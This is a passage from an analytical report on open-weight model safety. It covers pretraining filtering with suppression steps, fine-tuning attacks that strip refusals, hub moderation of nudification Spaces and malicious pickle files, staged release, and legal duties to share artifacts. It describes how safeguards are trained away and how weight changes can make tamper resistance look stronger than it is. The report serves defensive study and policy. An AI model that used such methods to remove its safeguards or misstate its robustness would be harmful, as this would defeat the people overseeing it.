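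Glarou and Jaggi (2026), in *DETER*, went a step further and used some of the removed documents to push the model away from the subject. They chose medicine as a harmless stand-in for a dangerous field and filtered out 20% of the training text. After every 50 ordinary training steps, they took one step in the opposite direction on the most medical documents. In simplified form, with weights θ and learning rate η:

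ordinary step: θ ← θ − η ∇L(θ)

suppression step: θ ← θ + cη ∇M(θ)

L is the model's loss (its prediction error) on the filtered text, and M is its loss on the medical documents. The ordinary steps lower L, and the suppression steps raise M. The setting c controls the size of the suppression step and was 5 for most models and 3 for the largest.

The table shows how many tokens of medical papers, in millions, an attacker needed before a model predicted such papers as well as an unfiltered model does. The unlearning method, RMU, is meant to remove the knowledge after pretraining.

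| Parameters | Filtering alone | Filtering, then unlearning | Filtering with suppression |
|---|---|---|---|
| 113 million | 0.13 | 0.17 | 0.39 |
| 224 million | 0.12 | 0.17 | 0.47 |
| 521 million | 0.12 | 0.16 | 1.58 |
| 1,030 million | 0.10 | 0.15 | 2.09 |

Suppression made the attack on the largest model take about 20 times as many tokens, and this increase grew with model size. The barrier is still tiny, since the 2.09 million tokens required are about 0.01% of that model's pretraining data. The model also lost some ability in biology, the subject closest to the suppressed material that Glarou and Jaggi wanted to keep, though its predictions of general text barely changed.

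Filtering alone withstood about 100,000 tokens of further training in this experiment and 300 million in *Deep Ignorance*. The two experiments used different models, filters and measures. A tamper-resistance figure is hard to interpret without knowing the test used, because a model may get better at predicting medical papers as soon as it picks up their style, long before it can answer hard questions about them.

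Rosati, Carbo and colleagues (2026) pose a more serious challenge in *Removing Information Content Does Not Certify Tamper Resistance in Open-Weight Models*. They attacked the models that O'Brien's team had published. First they made a change to the filtered model's weights that took little compute and left its answers the same. In a short attack, the changed model then learned the training questions about as well as the unfiltered model did. A similar change made the unfiltered model learn more slowly than the original filtered one. The speed of an attack therefore depends partly on how the weights happen to represent the model, as well as on the information the model contains.

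Rosati and colleagues' evidence supports a narrower claim than their conclusion that filtering may have little or no effect on tamper resistance. The attack lasted only 293 updates, and on questions outside its training data the altered filtered model still scored 54%, against 60% for the unfiltered one. But a developer could use the same kind of change to make an ordinary model look resistant. An evaluator should therefore attack several equivalent forms of a model before accepting a claim about its durability.

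### Tamper-resistant training

Tamper-resistant training is meant to make the finished weights hard to retrain. In one common approach, the developer simulates an attacker's fine-tuning and adjusts the weights so that the simulated attack achieves less, much as TRACE does when training a repair patch. Anyone with the weights could do this after release, but an attacker would start from the original download, so the developer has to do it before anyone else has a copy.

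Researchers who propose such defenses often report that a model withstood thousands or tens of thousands of harmful examples. According to Casper and colleagues, even the best defenses last only several hundred training steps when other teams attack them. One step usually covers several examples, so the gap is smaller than it sounds. At 16 examples per step, 300 steps cover 4,800 examples. Still, several hundred steps take very little time or money, and defenses that last longer tend to damage the model's general knowledge and fluency.

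The defenses fail partly because developers train models against a narrow set of attacks, and a model that resists one attack may not resist another. *Open-Weight LLM Fine-Tuning Defenses are Susceptible to Simple Attacks* (2026) reports that attacks without fine-tuning also work against two of these defenses, and that no defense it tested fully resisted attack.

O'Brien and Casper helped write both *Deep Ignorance* and the survey that compares it favorably with later training, but the survey's evidence of failed defenses comes from tests by many different teams. Developers may also get more protection by combining filtering with later training. O'Brien and colleagues found that filtering plus circuit breaking resisted some attacks better than either did alone.

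### Testing what an attacker could make

Testing a model only as released can miss most of the danger, because refusals can hide its capabilities. On one set of written questions about biological threats, gpt-oss scored zero because it refused to answer. After Wallace and colleagues trained it to comply and made it better at biology, it scored above human experts.

Wallace and colleagues assumed a skilled attacker with good training software and millions of dollars for computing. They first removed the model's refusals, with little loss of general ability, and then tried to make the model as capable as possible in biology and cybersecurity. OpenAI rates a model's biological capability "High" if it can meaningfully help novices create known threats. OpenAI's *gpt-oss-120b & gpt-oss-20b Model Card* (2025) reports that an internal advisory group reviewed the results and concluded that the retrained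 model did not reach "High" capability in either field.

The retrained model did worse than o3, a closed OpenAI model, on all but one of OpenAI's biology tests. On four tests from SecureBio, a nonprofit that works on biological risks, it performed about as well as o3 on average and 3 to 5 points better than DeepSeek R1-0528, an open model. OpenAI argued that releasing gpt-oss would add little to what other open models offered. OpenAI had not retrained those models, so it probably underestimated what an attacker could get from them, which makes its argument somewhat stronger.

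The conclusion will also become less reliable over time, because OpenAI used its best training methods of August 2025 and attackers can apply newer methods to the same weights for years. A developer should therefore leave a margin below any danger threshold. If it can't run a full simulated attack, it can at least remove the refusals from a private copy and repeat its tests of dangerous knowledge.

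Casper and colleagues examined ten widely downloaded model families from 2025 and found a reported test under hostile fine-tuning only for gpt-oss. Documentation for six of the families mentioned curating data for safety, but none of the ten families' documentation mentioned tamper-resistant training or staged release.

### Releasing in stages

In a staged release, a developer first gives access to a small group, then to customers through an API, and publishes the weights last. It can change its mind at any point before publishing them. The Chinese company Z.ai tried this with GLM-5.3. According to KIberblick's *GLM-5.3* (2026), it announced the model on August 14, 2026, but held back the weights because the model had become better than planned at finding security flaws. The model scored 54.4 on ExploitBench, which tests the ability to turn such flaws into attacks, up from 24.4 for the previous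 version.

*The Powerful Chinese Model Experts Warned About-and Waited for-Is Here* (2026) reports that Z.ai first gave GLM-5.3 to trusted partners. Z.ai spent two extra weeks on safety evaluation, according to IT之家's *智谱开源GLM-5.3模型权重，主打智能体编程与网络防御* (2026), and published the weights on August 28. During that time, partners could use the model to look for flaws in their own software before criminals had it. But a software maker may need more than two weeks to write and test a fix, and its customers often take months to install one.

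*China's Z.ai Claims GLM-5.3 Rivals Anthropic's Mythos 5 in Cyber Defence* (2026) lists three kinds of protection that Z.ai had added: screening of risky requests, monitoring of the model's work, and training to reject malicious tasks. Only the training is part of the weights, so someone who runs a downloaded copy can leave out the screening and monitoring. An evaluation of the hosted service would therefore overstate the safety of the downloaded model.

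A researcher at Concordia AI, a Beijing AI safety organization, said this was the first case they knew of in which a Chinese lab publicly cited safety to justify delaying a weight release. Concordia AI later wrote a risk framework with Z.ai, so the researcher is not a fully independent observer.

### What a well-meaning deployer gains and lacks

If the tutoring company replaces its closed model with gpt-oss on its own machines, it becomes the host and can use most of the safeguards that were unavailable to it through an API. OpenAI warns in the model card that some companies will have to add their own safeguards to match those in its hosted products.

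| Task | What the company can now do | What it usually lacks |
|---|---|---|
| Filtering | Check every request and answer | The developer's records of earlier attacks |
| Probing | Read activations at any layer | The developer's labelled examples |
| Repair | Change the weights, using any of the repairs described earlier | The original safety data, and sometimes the base checkpoint |
| Logging | Keep complete records under its own rules | Other companies' records of the same attacker |
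| Investigation | Rerun the exact model and compare checkpoints | The pretraining data |
| Updates | Choose when to install a new version | Direct notice of flaws |

Some of these gaps are easy to fill. Alibaba, IBM and NVIDIA have published filter models that a deployer can run beside the main model. A developer could also publish its safety examples without releasing its whole training set. Missing information about the pretraining data is harder to replace. When Thinking Machines Lab released Inkling, the programmer Simon Willison found almost nothing of interest in its training-data documentation. A deployer can then test the model's behavior but can't check what the developer removed from the training data.

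The most serious gap may be that a developer can't warn the users of its weights when it discovers a hidden trigger or a broken safeguard, because it doesn't know who they are. The company should name someone to watch the developer's announcements and should rerun its own safety tests regularly. Once it learns of a fix, the company may still have to retrain its adapter for the new version and test the result before pupils use it.

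### Rollback and hostile users

When OpenAI rolled back GPT-4o in April 2025, its customers didn't have to do anything. If gpt-oss had needed a similar fix, OpenAI could only have posted a warning and a corrected model. The company acknowledges in the gpt-oss model card that it cannot add further protections to existing copies or "revoke access" after release.

A well-meaning user might switch to the corrected model, but a hostile user would keep whichever version was easiest to misuse, run it without filters or logs, and train away its refusals. *Deep Ignorance*, a blog post by EleutherAI, the nonprofit research group behind much of the filtering study, argues that refusal training and input filters can plausibly work only where people use a model through interfaces its developer monitors.

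Licences have similar limits. IT之家 reports that GLM-5.3's licence requires a security review only from organizations with annual revenue above $10 billion that want to offer the model as a service. Unlike a large cloud company, a criminal group has no reason to comply.

Not every attacker needs the skill to modify a model. Once one expert has removed the safeguards and uploaded the result, anyone with suitable hardware can run it. Casper and colleagues report that people have already fine-tuned thousands of open text models specifically to disable their safeguards. Hardware still limits who can run the largest models. KIberblick gives 217 GB as the minimum for GLM-5.3, far more than an ordinary personal computer can handle. That will stop many casual users, but a well-funded group can rent the machines.

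### The Concordia AI and Z.ai framework

In November 2026, Concordia AI and Z.ai (2026), in *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework*, proposed a way to decide whether to publish a powerful model's weights. They ask developers to consider four things together:

- **Deployment environment:** where people will run the model, and under what oversight.
- **Threat source:** who might misuse it, from ordinary users to groups with the resources of an AI company.
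- **Enabling capability:** what the model can do after a skilled attacker has modified it.
- **Societal resilience:** how well society can withstand the harm, for example through better network defenses or checks on orders for synthetic DNA.

The first three determine how much risk a release creates, and the fourth how much society can absorb. Concordia AI and Z.ai set a lower danger threshold for open-weight models than for hosted ones, because open weights let more people modify a model with less oversight. The developer then places the model in one of three zones.

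| Zone | Condition | Decision |
|---|---|---|
| Green | Risk is broadly acceptable, even for versions that someone has modified to cause harm | Publish the weights with documentation, and watch for reports of problems |
| Yellow | Risk is tolerable only with further measures by the developer and hosting platforms | Restrict or stage access, for example to vetted researchers or through an API |
| Red | The model crosses a red line in an area such as biological threats or cyberattacks | Suspend or postpone release |

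The move from yellow to green is the difficult step, because restricted access can keep a yellow-zone model's risk tolerable only until its weights become public. Completing a staged release doesn't by itself make a model safe to publish. By this reasoning, Z.ai should have published GLM-5.3 only if its tests also showed acceptable risk from hostile modifications. Concordia AI and Z.ai present the release as an example of good practice, but they don't give test results that would let an outsider check this.

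The framework recommends weighing the four factors together but gives no formula, so two companies could reasonably put the same model in different zones. Z.ai also has a commercial interest in releasing its own models. The choice of zone would be more credible if an outside auditor checked it using the weights and the results of the hostile fine-tuning tests.

Concordia AI and Z.ai advise developers to compare each model with what is already available, as OpenAI did for gpt-oss. They also warn that small increases in risk add up. If each of ten releases is 5% more capable than the one before, the total increase is 63%, though each developer can truthfully say its own model added little. Developers should therefore also compare a new model with a fixed baseline, such as the best open model of two years ago.

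After release, companies that adapt, host or deploy the model need their own safety procedures, because the developer's procedures don't cover them. Under the European Union's Code of Practice, someone who modifies a general-purpose model becomes its "provider" if the changes significantly affect its generality, capabilities or systemic risk. Concordia AI and Z.ai say it is still unsettled who is responsible when someone modifies an open model to cause harm.

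### The arguments for and against open release

The strongest practical argument for openness is that outsiders can check a developer's claims. Rosati and colleagues could challenge the filtering results because O'Brien's team had published both the filtered and the unfiltered models. With API access alone, Rosati's team could not have changed the weights and repeated the attack. Thinking Machines Lab's *A Safe Path to Open Weights* argues more broadly that safe open models are public goods because they let many people work on AI safety and inspect the developer's training choices.

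Open weights also help with local defense. Hugging Face used an open model to investigate the attack on its systems after commercial providers blocked its logs. A hospital can run a model without sending patient records to anyone, and a research group can adapt one to a language that large companies neglect. Users also depend less on a single provider. When Anthropic had to disable Fable 5 for all its customers in June 2026, companies running open models could keep working.

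The same facts also support caution, because nobody can switch off a criminal's copy any more than a hospital's. *Beyond the Binary* (2026) criticizes treating openness as a goal in itself, even when nobody has shown how to achieve it safely, and proposes a tiered approach. CFG's *Can open weight models ever be safe* suggests stricter conditions for more advanced systems and, in future, giving some weights only to verified users. Limiting access to verified users would keep out casual attackers, but a single leak would undo the restriction, as happened with Mistral's Miqu-70B.

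Much of the disagreement is about whether defenders can adapt faster than attackers. In cybersecurity they have a reasonable chance, because the model that finds a flaw can also help to fix it, and a staged release can give defenders access first. In biology, attackers might need only a working method, while defenders may need new vaccines, wider screening of DNA orders and years of preparation. A two-week delay before full release would therefore help defenders much less in biology than in cybersecurity.

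The other disagreement is about how much a release adds. If an equally capable model is already available to download, holding back another one protects few people and denies researchers a useful tool. If the model would be the first open one to give serious help with a biological weapon, the developer should keep the weights private. It can still offer the model for harmless uses through an API and publish the weights later if defenses improve.

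## Model hubs

Once a developer has published its weights, most people download them from a model hub. A hub can't recall downloaded copies either, but it can decide which files stay up, who may download them and how easily people find them. The dominant hub is Hugging Face, which NVIDIA has agreed to buy for about $12.9 billion. *NVIDIA to Acquire Hugging Face*, by NVIDIA's chief executive (Huang, 2026), reports more than 3 million models and 18 million users there.

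### What a hub holds

| What the hub has | What it can do with it |
|---|---|
| Copies of weights and adapters | Scan, test, compare or remove them |
| Model pages and stated lineage | Add warnings, and find models that name a faulty parent |
| Download counts | Decide which models to test first |
| Uploader accounts | Contact or suspend the uploader |

A hub usually doesn't have a model's training data unless the uploader shares it, and it has no prompts or answers from people who run the model elsewhere. In 2024 Hugging Face told the US government that hubs set rules for the model rather than for each use, which fits what hubs can observe.

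The uploader often knows much more about a model than the hub does, including what the training data contained. According to ConductAtlas' *Hugging Face Content Policy*, an archived copy from August 2026, uploaders must take steps beforehand to reduce the risk that a model could generate child sexual exploitation or pro-terror material. An uploader who trained a model to generate such material will ignore the rule.

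### Hubs that also run models

Hugging Face also offers Spaces, small web apps that let anyone try a model in a browser. A hub that runs models for users is also a host, and Partnership on AI's *Risk Mitigation Strategies for the Open Foundation Model Value Chain* says that such a hub may be able to monitor use much as an app developer can. Civitai, a hub for image models, has also let users generate images on its site. 404 Media's *Civitai and OctoML Introduce Radical New Measures to Stop Abuse* reports that a contractor, OctoML, generated the images from users' prompts on Amazon's servers. This gave OctoML access to the prompts, which stored model files would not have revealed, and its executives said some of the resulting images could count as child sexual abuse material.

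*Unmoderated by Design* (Bouchaud and Semenzin, 2026) examines how well Spaces guard against non-consensual intimate imagery, meaning sexual images of real people made without their agreement. The researchers had a language model read the source code of popular Spaces that produce images or video. The model found that only 3% checked outputs and none checked prompts or uploaded photos. The researchers also asked nine leading image-editing models to undress a person in an AI-generated photo, and seven complied.

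They then ran their own image-editing Spaces for a week, logging each request and returning an error message instead of an image. Of 1,081 requests, 73% were sexual, and 83% of those were attempts to undress or sexualize the person in the photo. The experiment also shows that whoever writes a Space can keep its users' prompts, even though Hugging Face provides the platform.

Hugging Face has reportedly said that it was technically unable to filter prompts or scan outputs across the whole platform. Senator Margaret Wood Hassan of the Joint Economic Committee (2026) wrote in July to ask the company what it had tried. Bouchaud and Faddoul (2026), in *Automated Detection of NCII Capability*, answer the related objection that nobody can moderate Spaces because each one runs its author's code. They found that 83% of the 55 top trending image-editing Spaces use Gradio, a toolkit that lets other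 software send requests to an app automatically. A hub can therefore test most of these apps. Filtering real users' requests is different because the hub would have to place a check between the user and the author's code.

### Identity checks and gated downloads

A gate requires people to request access before they download a model. On Hugging Face, the uploader decides whether to add one. By default, anyone who shares their contact details with the uploader is approved automatically, but the uploader can instead approve each person by hand. The uploader can also withdraw access later, though this blocks only new downloads.

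Manual approval can keep honest users waiting a long time. In the forum thread *Gated Repo Permission Still Pending*, a user was still waiting for access to several of Meta's Llama models, and another user suggested downloading an ungated copy from a different account. An attacker can download the same copy. A hub could make gates more effective by extending each one to exact copies, which it can find by their hashes, and to models whose stated parent is the gated model. It would still miss altered copies with no stated parent unless it also ran lineage tests.

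Even with automatic approval, Hugging Face lets the owner download a report of who has access. If the developer later finds a hidden trigger in the model, it can write to these people, which it can't do for anonymous downloads.

A hub could also verify uploaders' identities to keep suspended users from returning. But this would deter people with good reasons to stay anonymous, and an attacker could buy or steal a verified account. Checking only those who upload very capable models, or models that can edit photos of people, would affect far fewer users.

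### Scanning files for malicious code

Some model files can run harmful code on the computer that opens them. Python's pickle format, for example, can store instructions as well as numbers, and the computer carries out those instructions when it loads the file. An attacker can add an instruction that installs a password-stealing program. A scanner lists the functions the file would call and looks for dangerous ones without running the file. The newer safetensors format avoids this risk because it stores only numbers and descriptive labels.

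According to eSafety's *Hugging Face*, a guide from Australia's online safety regulator, the security company Protect AI scans models on Hugging Face for malicious code, and users can see the results before downloading. Scanning takes little compute because the scanner doesn't have to run the model. It can wrongly flag a harmless file that uses an unusual function, and it can miss an attack that calls a dangerous function indirectly or sits in a separate script. Datasets need scanning too, because the July 2026 break-in at Hugging Face began with a dataset.

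A clean scan means that a file is probably safe to load, but the model inside may still explain how to build a bomb. The scan can't detect that behavior because it comes from billions of weights working together, and no single weight looks malicious. A model that refuses every harmful request can also come in a file that steals the user's passwords. The tutoring company therefore has to scan the file and test how the model behaves.

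### Testing what a model does

To test behavior, the hub has to run the model and judge its answers. Bouchaud and Faddoul built a prototype that does this for image-editing Spaces. It uses two tests on the output:

1. Does a detector find sexual content?
2. Does a face-recognition program match the face to the one in the original photo?

The prototype counts an image as non-consensual intimate imagery only if it is explicit and depicts an identifiable person. It found several Spaces that could undress people in photos. It can miss images that sexualize someone who remains clothed, and its results depend on the threshold the tester sets for matching faces. It also needs an input photo, so it can't detect a model trained to produce one celebrity's face from text alone. Bouchaud and Faddoul suggest adding a celebrity-recognition program to detect such models.

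A tester should never generate child abuse images to check a model. *Detecting inappropriate material used to train AI image generation models* (2026) proposes a combination of checks, including an inspection of the model's parameters. The paper leaves controlled experiments to future work, so a hub can't yet rely on this method.

Text models raise a different difficulty, because a failed refusal test doesn't prove that a model breaks the hub's rules. An ordinary base checkpoint would fail too. Stokel-Walker (2026), in *Hugging Face appears to be hosting a load of models*, reports that in July the site had more than 6,500 models tagged as having had their safeguards removed, often called "abliterated" models. The developer of one tool for removing refusals told Stokel-Walker that the tool merely turns a model into "an answering machine". Hugging Face's policy bans models *designed* to break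 into systems or write malicious code, which may not cover a model that simply answers everything.

Under *Synthetic Media and AI Tools*, GitHub judges a project in context, including how its makers configure and market it. This helps when the description is honest, but an uploader can rewrite a model page in a minute. A hub should therefore use both the model's test result and its page, and ask the uploader to explain any conflict between them.

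### What testing every upload would cost

Hugging Face had over 2.9 million models in July 2026 and more than 3 million by early September, which suggests a net gain of roughly 1,500 to 2,700 a day. The estimate is very rough because both counts are rounded and deletions hide some uploads. Suppose the hub receives 2,500 models a day and sends each one 500 prompts, for 1.25 million answers in total. The other assumptions are:

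- 95% of uploads are small. Each takes six minutes on one graphics processor, five to fetch and load the model and one to write the answers.
- 5% are large. Each takes an hour on eight processors.
- A processor costs $4 an hour.

The small models then need 2,375 × 0.1 ≈ 238 processor-hours a day, and the large ones need 125 × 8 = 1,000. Testing both groups would cost about $4,950 a day, or $1.8 million a year. Testing the 3 million models already on the site would add a one-time cost of about $5.9 million at the same average price per model.

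Using fewer prompts saves little time. With 50 prompts, testing a small model takes 5.1 minutes instead of six, because the hub still has to load it. Fifty prompts would easily expose a model that never refuses, but if a model answers 5% of harmful requests, the hub would see no harmful answers about 8% of the time.

Testing fewer models saves far more. The table compares a random sample with a ranking by downloads. It assumes that downloads follow a common pattern in which the second most popular model gets half as many as the first, the third gets a third as many, and so on. The share that goes to the top k of n models is then

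(1 + 1/2 + … + 1/k) / (1 + 1/2 + … + 1/n)

| Models tested each day | Daily cost | Share of downloads covered |
|---|---|---|
| All 2,500 | $4,950 | 100% |
| 250 at random | $495 | About 10% |
| 250 most downloaded | $495 | 73% |
| 100 most downloaded | $198 | 62% |

Popular models may be larger than average. If half of the top 100 were large, testing them would cost about $1,620, a third of the price of testing everything. The hub also has to wait for downloads before it can rank a model, so some people will have a copy before the hub tests it. It could avoid part of that delay by testing new uploads from popular accounts first.

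Download counts are a poor measure of danger for some harms. An adapter made to generate fake nude images of one schoolgirl can harm her after a single download. A hub should therefore also test a random sample of uploads, and every upload in certain categories, such as apps that edit photos of people.

The tests also require staff time. If they wrongly flag 1% of uploads, reviewers would have 25 false alarms a day. At half an hour each, these would take about 12 hours, which two people could handle. Large companies can afford such a programme. Hugging Face's annual revenue was running at about $100 million in June 2026, according to Transformer's *Hugging Face hosts nudification tools targeting a former Trump cabinet official*, and the computing in this example would cost less than 2% of that. A small volunteer hub could afford only the ranked version, or could reuse a larger hub's results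 for files with the same hash.

### Warning labels and search ranking

Hugging Face can take several steps short of removing a model. ConductAtlas quotes a policy that lets the company ask for changes, add a "Not for All Audiences" tag or "unrank" the model, which presumably makes it less prominent in listings. These steps take little effort, and a mistaken label harms an uploader less than a mistaken deletion.

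A label that helps some people avoid a model also helps others find it. Bouchaud and Semenzin found undressing tools by searching for Spaces tagged as not safe for work. Unranking can help, but it doesn't affect anyone who has a direct link.

A hub could also publish test results on each model page. The tutoring company would learn more from a result like "Answered 46 of 50 harmful requests" than from the uploader's safety notes, which Han and Takahashi found to be a poor guide. The hub should show the test date and the exact version it tested, since the uploader may replace the files later.

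### Removing models of real people

The best-documented removal effort began in May 2025, when Civitai announced a ban on models made to depict real people. 404 Media's *Civitai Ban of Real People Content Deals Major Blow* reports that Civitai acted under pressure from payment processors and cited new laws in the US and Europe. Civitai deleted at least 50,000 models.

Many of the deleted models soon reappeared. In July 2025, 404 Media's *Hugging Face Is Hosting 5,000 Nonconsensual AI Models of Real People* reported that Civitai's users had organized on the chat service Discord, copied the models and uploaded them to Hugging Face, some using software that handled whole batches. Hugging Face hosted more than 5,000, equal to about a tenth of the minimum number deleted. Many more copies may have been on private computers, where nobody could count them.

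The uploaders gave the copies names such as "Test model", so a search for a celebrity's name on Hugging Face didn't find them. People found them through a separate website that matched each deleted model's old name or hash to its new address. The removal probably made the models harder to find for someone who didn't know about that site, but it didn't stop the people who had organized to keep them.

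Civitai gave the original uploaders short notice before deletion. Such notice lets honest uploaders save their work or appeal, but it also gives archivists time to copy everything. A hub could block downloads for everyone except the uploader on the day it announces a ban, then hear appeals before deleting anything.

The two hubs also had different rules. Hugging Face banned sexual content made without consent but did not explicitly ban models of real people. Two of the copied models depicted Vladimir Putin, and someone might want to use them for satire. Most of the others depicted female celebrities. A reviewer who saw only a generic name and a weights file could hardly tell these cases apart without running the model or tracing it to its old Civitai page.

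Hugging Face's response was slow and partial. Transformer's *Why is Hugging Face hosting tools to make deepfake porn* found the models still up more than a week after 404 Media's report. After Transformer sent Hugging Face a list of addresses, the company removed some of the models but did not ban the main uploaders. In June 2026, Transformer found many similar tools on the site, including more than a dozen, all from one user, that targeted prominent political figures. Most of the uploaders from its earlier investigation still had accounts, though some or all of their content was gone.

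Hashes could have automated much of this work. Two researchers at the University of Zurich had a spreadsheet with the hash of every deleted model. If Civitai had shared such a list, Hugging Face could have compared it with the hashes of new uploads and blocked exact copies, whatever their names. To catch altered copies, Hugging Face would also need to compare the weights, which takes fairly little compute for small files such as adapters.

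According to Hugging Face's *Moderation* page, reporting a repository opens a public discussion. The discussion can alert the uploader and draw more attention to a model of a private person. The company also accepts reports by email, which is better for a victim.

Removal decisions can be hard to predict. In October 2026 Hugging Face took down a version of GLM-5.3 whose name advertised it for offensive hacking. Stokel-Walker found that the same uploader still offered another version without refusals, under a name that didn't mention hacking, and that other accounts still openly marketed models for attacks. The company didn't explain the difference. 404 Media's *Hugging Face Removes Singing AI Models of Xi But Not of Biden* reported an earlier case, in which the company took down models of Xi's singing voice and left Biden's up. If the hub published a short reason for each removal, uploaders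 and critics could see whether it applies its rules evenly.

Casper and colleagues note that withdrawing a model can make it much less accessible. But determined users can already get models without a hub. Members of *LibreAGI* (2026), for example, store models on one another's computers, and most of these models have had their refusals removed. A hub that deletes a model should keep a private copy and its hash, where the law allows, because an investigator may later need to know exactly what people downloaded.

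### Distributing fixes

A hub can also help well-meaning users by offering corrected models, safety adapters and filters. It has a large audience and knows which models are listed as derived from a faulty one, so it can put a notice on all of their pages. Owners of existing fine-tunes still have to redo the fine-tuning from the corrected parent or apply a patch that works across the model family, such as Han and Takahashi's adapter.

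The author of a Space can add a filter that scores image-editing prompts for the risk of creating non-consensual intimate imagery. hfmlsoc's *Model Card for NCII-Light-Guard v0.1* describes one such filter, a 270-million-parameter classifier that takes a few lines of code to add. On test prompts similar to its training data, it scored 0.92 on F1, a measure from 0 to 1 that penalizes both missed cases and false alarms. It doesn't analyze the photo, and its training data was mainly English, whereas Bouchaud and Semenzin received requests in 33 languages.

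The page showed 28 downloads in a month. People who build Spaces have little reason to look for a filter that refuses some of their users' requests, so leaving the choice to them is unlikely to protect many people. Hugging Face could include the filter in its templates for new image-editing Spaces and require a reason for turning it off. In a discussion on the site titled *Illegal or restricted content*, someone who appears to be a site moderator asked a Space's operator to add guardrails and warned of possible action otherwise. Including a link to a suitable filter in that message would save a cooperative operator from finding or building one.

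The hub should publish a fix as a new version and leave the old files in place, because existing adapters depend on the old weights. It should also mark the old version as faulty and notify the people who downloaded it through gated access.

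## Assigning safeguards when the responsible party lacks an artifact

A company can be responsible for a model without holding its weights. For example, a bank that puts an AI assistant on its website is responsible to its customers and regulator for what the assistant says. If another company hosts the model, the bank can't read the activations or repair the weights. The host or developer can give the bank the activations or weights, do this work for the bank, or take over the responsibility.

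### Giving the artifact to the responsible party

A transfer is easiest if the artifact is small and reveals little. A developer could send customers a probe, a safety adapter or a set of test questions under an ordinary confidentiality agreement. The contract should identify the exact model version the artifact fits, preferably by hash, and require the developer to supply a new artifact whenever it updates the model. It should also specify what the customer may do with the artifact. For example, a bank that receives a base checkpoint for a repair needs permission to modify it and a deadline for deleting it.

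A developer that shares a safety vector can unintentionally reveal the unaligned weights, because anyone who has the aligned weights can subtract the vector from them. If the developer made the vector from its base checkpoint, sending it to a customer who has the aligned weights also gives them the base checkpoint. A patch like TRACE's doesn't expose another checkpoint this way, so a developer that wants to keep its base checkpoint private should send a patch instead.

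Test questions lose their value if someone trains on them. A developer can reduce this risk by giving the customer half the questions and keeping the rest. Suppose each half has 300 questions, and the customer's model gives harmful answers to 2% of the half the customer received and 20% of the other half. The customer has probably trained on the questions it received, perhaps by accident, and the 20% figure is the more reliable measure of the model's safety.

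### Having the holder do the work

A developer is unlikely to give a bank the weights of its best closed model just so the bank can run a probe. The bank can instead describe the probe it wants and supply labelled examples, and the host can record the activations, train the probe and send back alerts. The examples should use invented names and account numbers so that the bank doesn't pass customer data to the host.

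The bank also needs a way to check that the probe works. It could slip 50 known fraud requests into its traffic each month and count the alerts. If the probe catches 90% of such requests, the host should flag about 45, and would flag fewer than 40 only about 1% of the time. A count of 30 would give the bank good reason to complain.

Repairs can work the same way. The bank sends the prompts that produced bad outputs, the provider patches the model, and the bank tests the new version through the API before customers use it. The contract should set a deadline for the patch, because a provider with thousands of customers may not consider one bank's problem urgent.

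An audit is harder to delegate because a holder that audits its own model has an incentive to report no problems. The holder can let an independent auditor work on its premises and send the bank the report. One audit of a widely used model could serve hundreds of customers, but it wouldn't cover the changes each customer made by fine-tuning.

### Moving the duty to the holder

Sometimes the bank can neither get the artifact nor check the holder's work. For example, only a fine-tuning provider can compare jobs from many customers, so it makes sense for the provider to be responsible for spotting hostile jobs. The provider should also be responsible if the customer might be the attacker, because giving a hostile customer a probe or a test set helps it avoid detection.

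A contract can make the provider pay for its failures, but it usually can't end the bank's responsibility to its customers and regulator. Even if the bank recovers its losses a year later, it has to deal with the customers who lost money in the meantime. If no supplier will accept the duty, the bank should limit the assistant to tasks where mistakes do little harm, such as giving branch opening hours.

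When a model's weights are open, there is often nobody to take on the duty. Common open-source licences disclaim liability, and the developer may not know that the bank uses its model.

### What the law requires developers to pass on

Article 53 of the EU AI Act applies to providers of general-purpose AI models, which can perform many kinds of task. Since August 2025, it has required these providers to give documentation to companies that build AI systems with their models. Providers of models already on the market by then have until August 2027. Annex XII lists the minimum contents, which include the model's intended tasks, acceptable uses, architecture, number of parameters and licence, as well as the type and origin of its training data and how the provider selected it. Providers may still protect trade secrets.

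The bank is entitled to this documentation if it builds its own assistant on the model. If it buys a finished assistant from a software vendor, the developer owes the documentation to the vendor, and the bank should ask for a copy in its contract with the vendor.

The provider of an open-source model doesn't have to supply this documentation if the licence lets people freely use, change and share the model, and the weights, architecture and usage information are public. The provider must still have a copyright policy and publish a summary of the training content. The exemption doesn't cover models with systemic risk, which the Act presumes for any model trained with more than 10²⁵ operations. A bank that downloads a smaller open model may therefore have a right to less information than one that rents a closed model, even though only the first bank has the weights.

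Under guidelines the European Commission published in July 2025, someone who modifies a model normally becomes its legal provider if the modification uses more than a third of the computing used to train the original. The modifier's duties then cover only the modification. If the modifier can't find out or estimate the original amount, the threshold is a third of 10²³ operations, or a third of 10²⁵ for a model with systemic risk.

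Few customers will come near this threshold. Suppose the bank fine-tunes a model that its developer trained on 15 trillion tokens. Fine-tuning takes roughly as much computing per token as the original training, so the threshold is about 5 trillion tokens. If the bank trains on 10,000 customer conversations of 1,000 tokens each and goes through them three times, it uses 30 million tokens, about 1/167,000 of the threshold.

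The threshold is easy to apply, but it measures effort and is a poor guide to danger. Qi and colleagues removed most of GPT-3.5 Turbo's refusals by fine-tuning it on ten examples. Someone who does the same to an open model and uploads the result would almost certainly not become its provider under this test. Other laws may still apply to them, as may the rules for any system they build with the model.

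US state laws on frontier AI mainly require developers to disclose information to the public and state officials. California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, covers developers of models trained with more than 10²⁶ operations. They must publish a report with each new model, and the largest must also publish a safety framework. A developer may redact trade secrets but must describe and justify the redaction. New York's RAISE Act, which takes effect on January 1, 2027, also requires safety frameworks and incident reports from large developers.

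Illinois's SB 315 goes further. It requires large frontier developers to hire a third party each year to audit their compliance with the law, according to *Embedded Assessments for Frontier AI* (Charnock, Williams and colleagues, 2026). The audits begin in 2028, according to the law firm Morrison Foerster. An audit of whether a developer follows its own framework may never examine a bank's fine-tuned version of the model.

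### Artifacts that no law makes anyone share

None of these laws gives a customer the right to:

- the base checkpoint, or any other weights
- a safety vector, adapter or patch
- a probe, or the activations needed to train one
- the developer's refusal examples or private test questions
- the original training data, as opposed to a description of it
- records of how an attacker used other companies' accounts

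Privacy law would often forbid the last of these anyway. Regulators have stronger powers than customers. Under Article 92 of the AI Act, the Commission can evaluate a general-purpose model and demand access to it through an API or other technical means, including its source code. A court may also order a company to produce evidence in a lawsuit. Neither route will help a bank that needs a repair this week, so the bank has to negotiate for these artifacts before signing the contract.

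A European bank has more bargaining power than most customers. The EU's Digital Operational Resilience Act (DORA) requires the bank's contracts for technology that supports critical or important functions to include rights of access, inspection and audit. These rights let the bank examine how its supplier works but don't entitle it to a copy of the model.

### Evaluators inside AI companies

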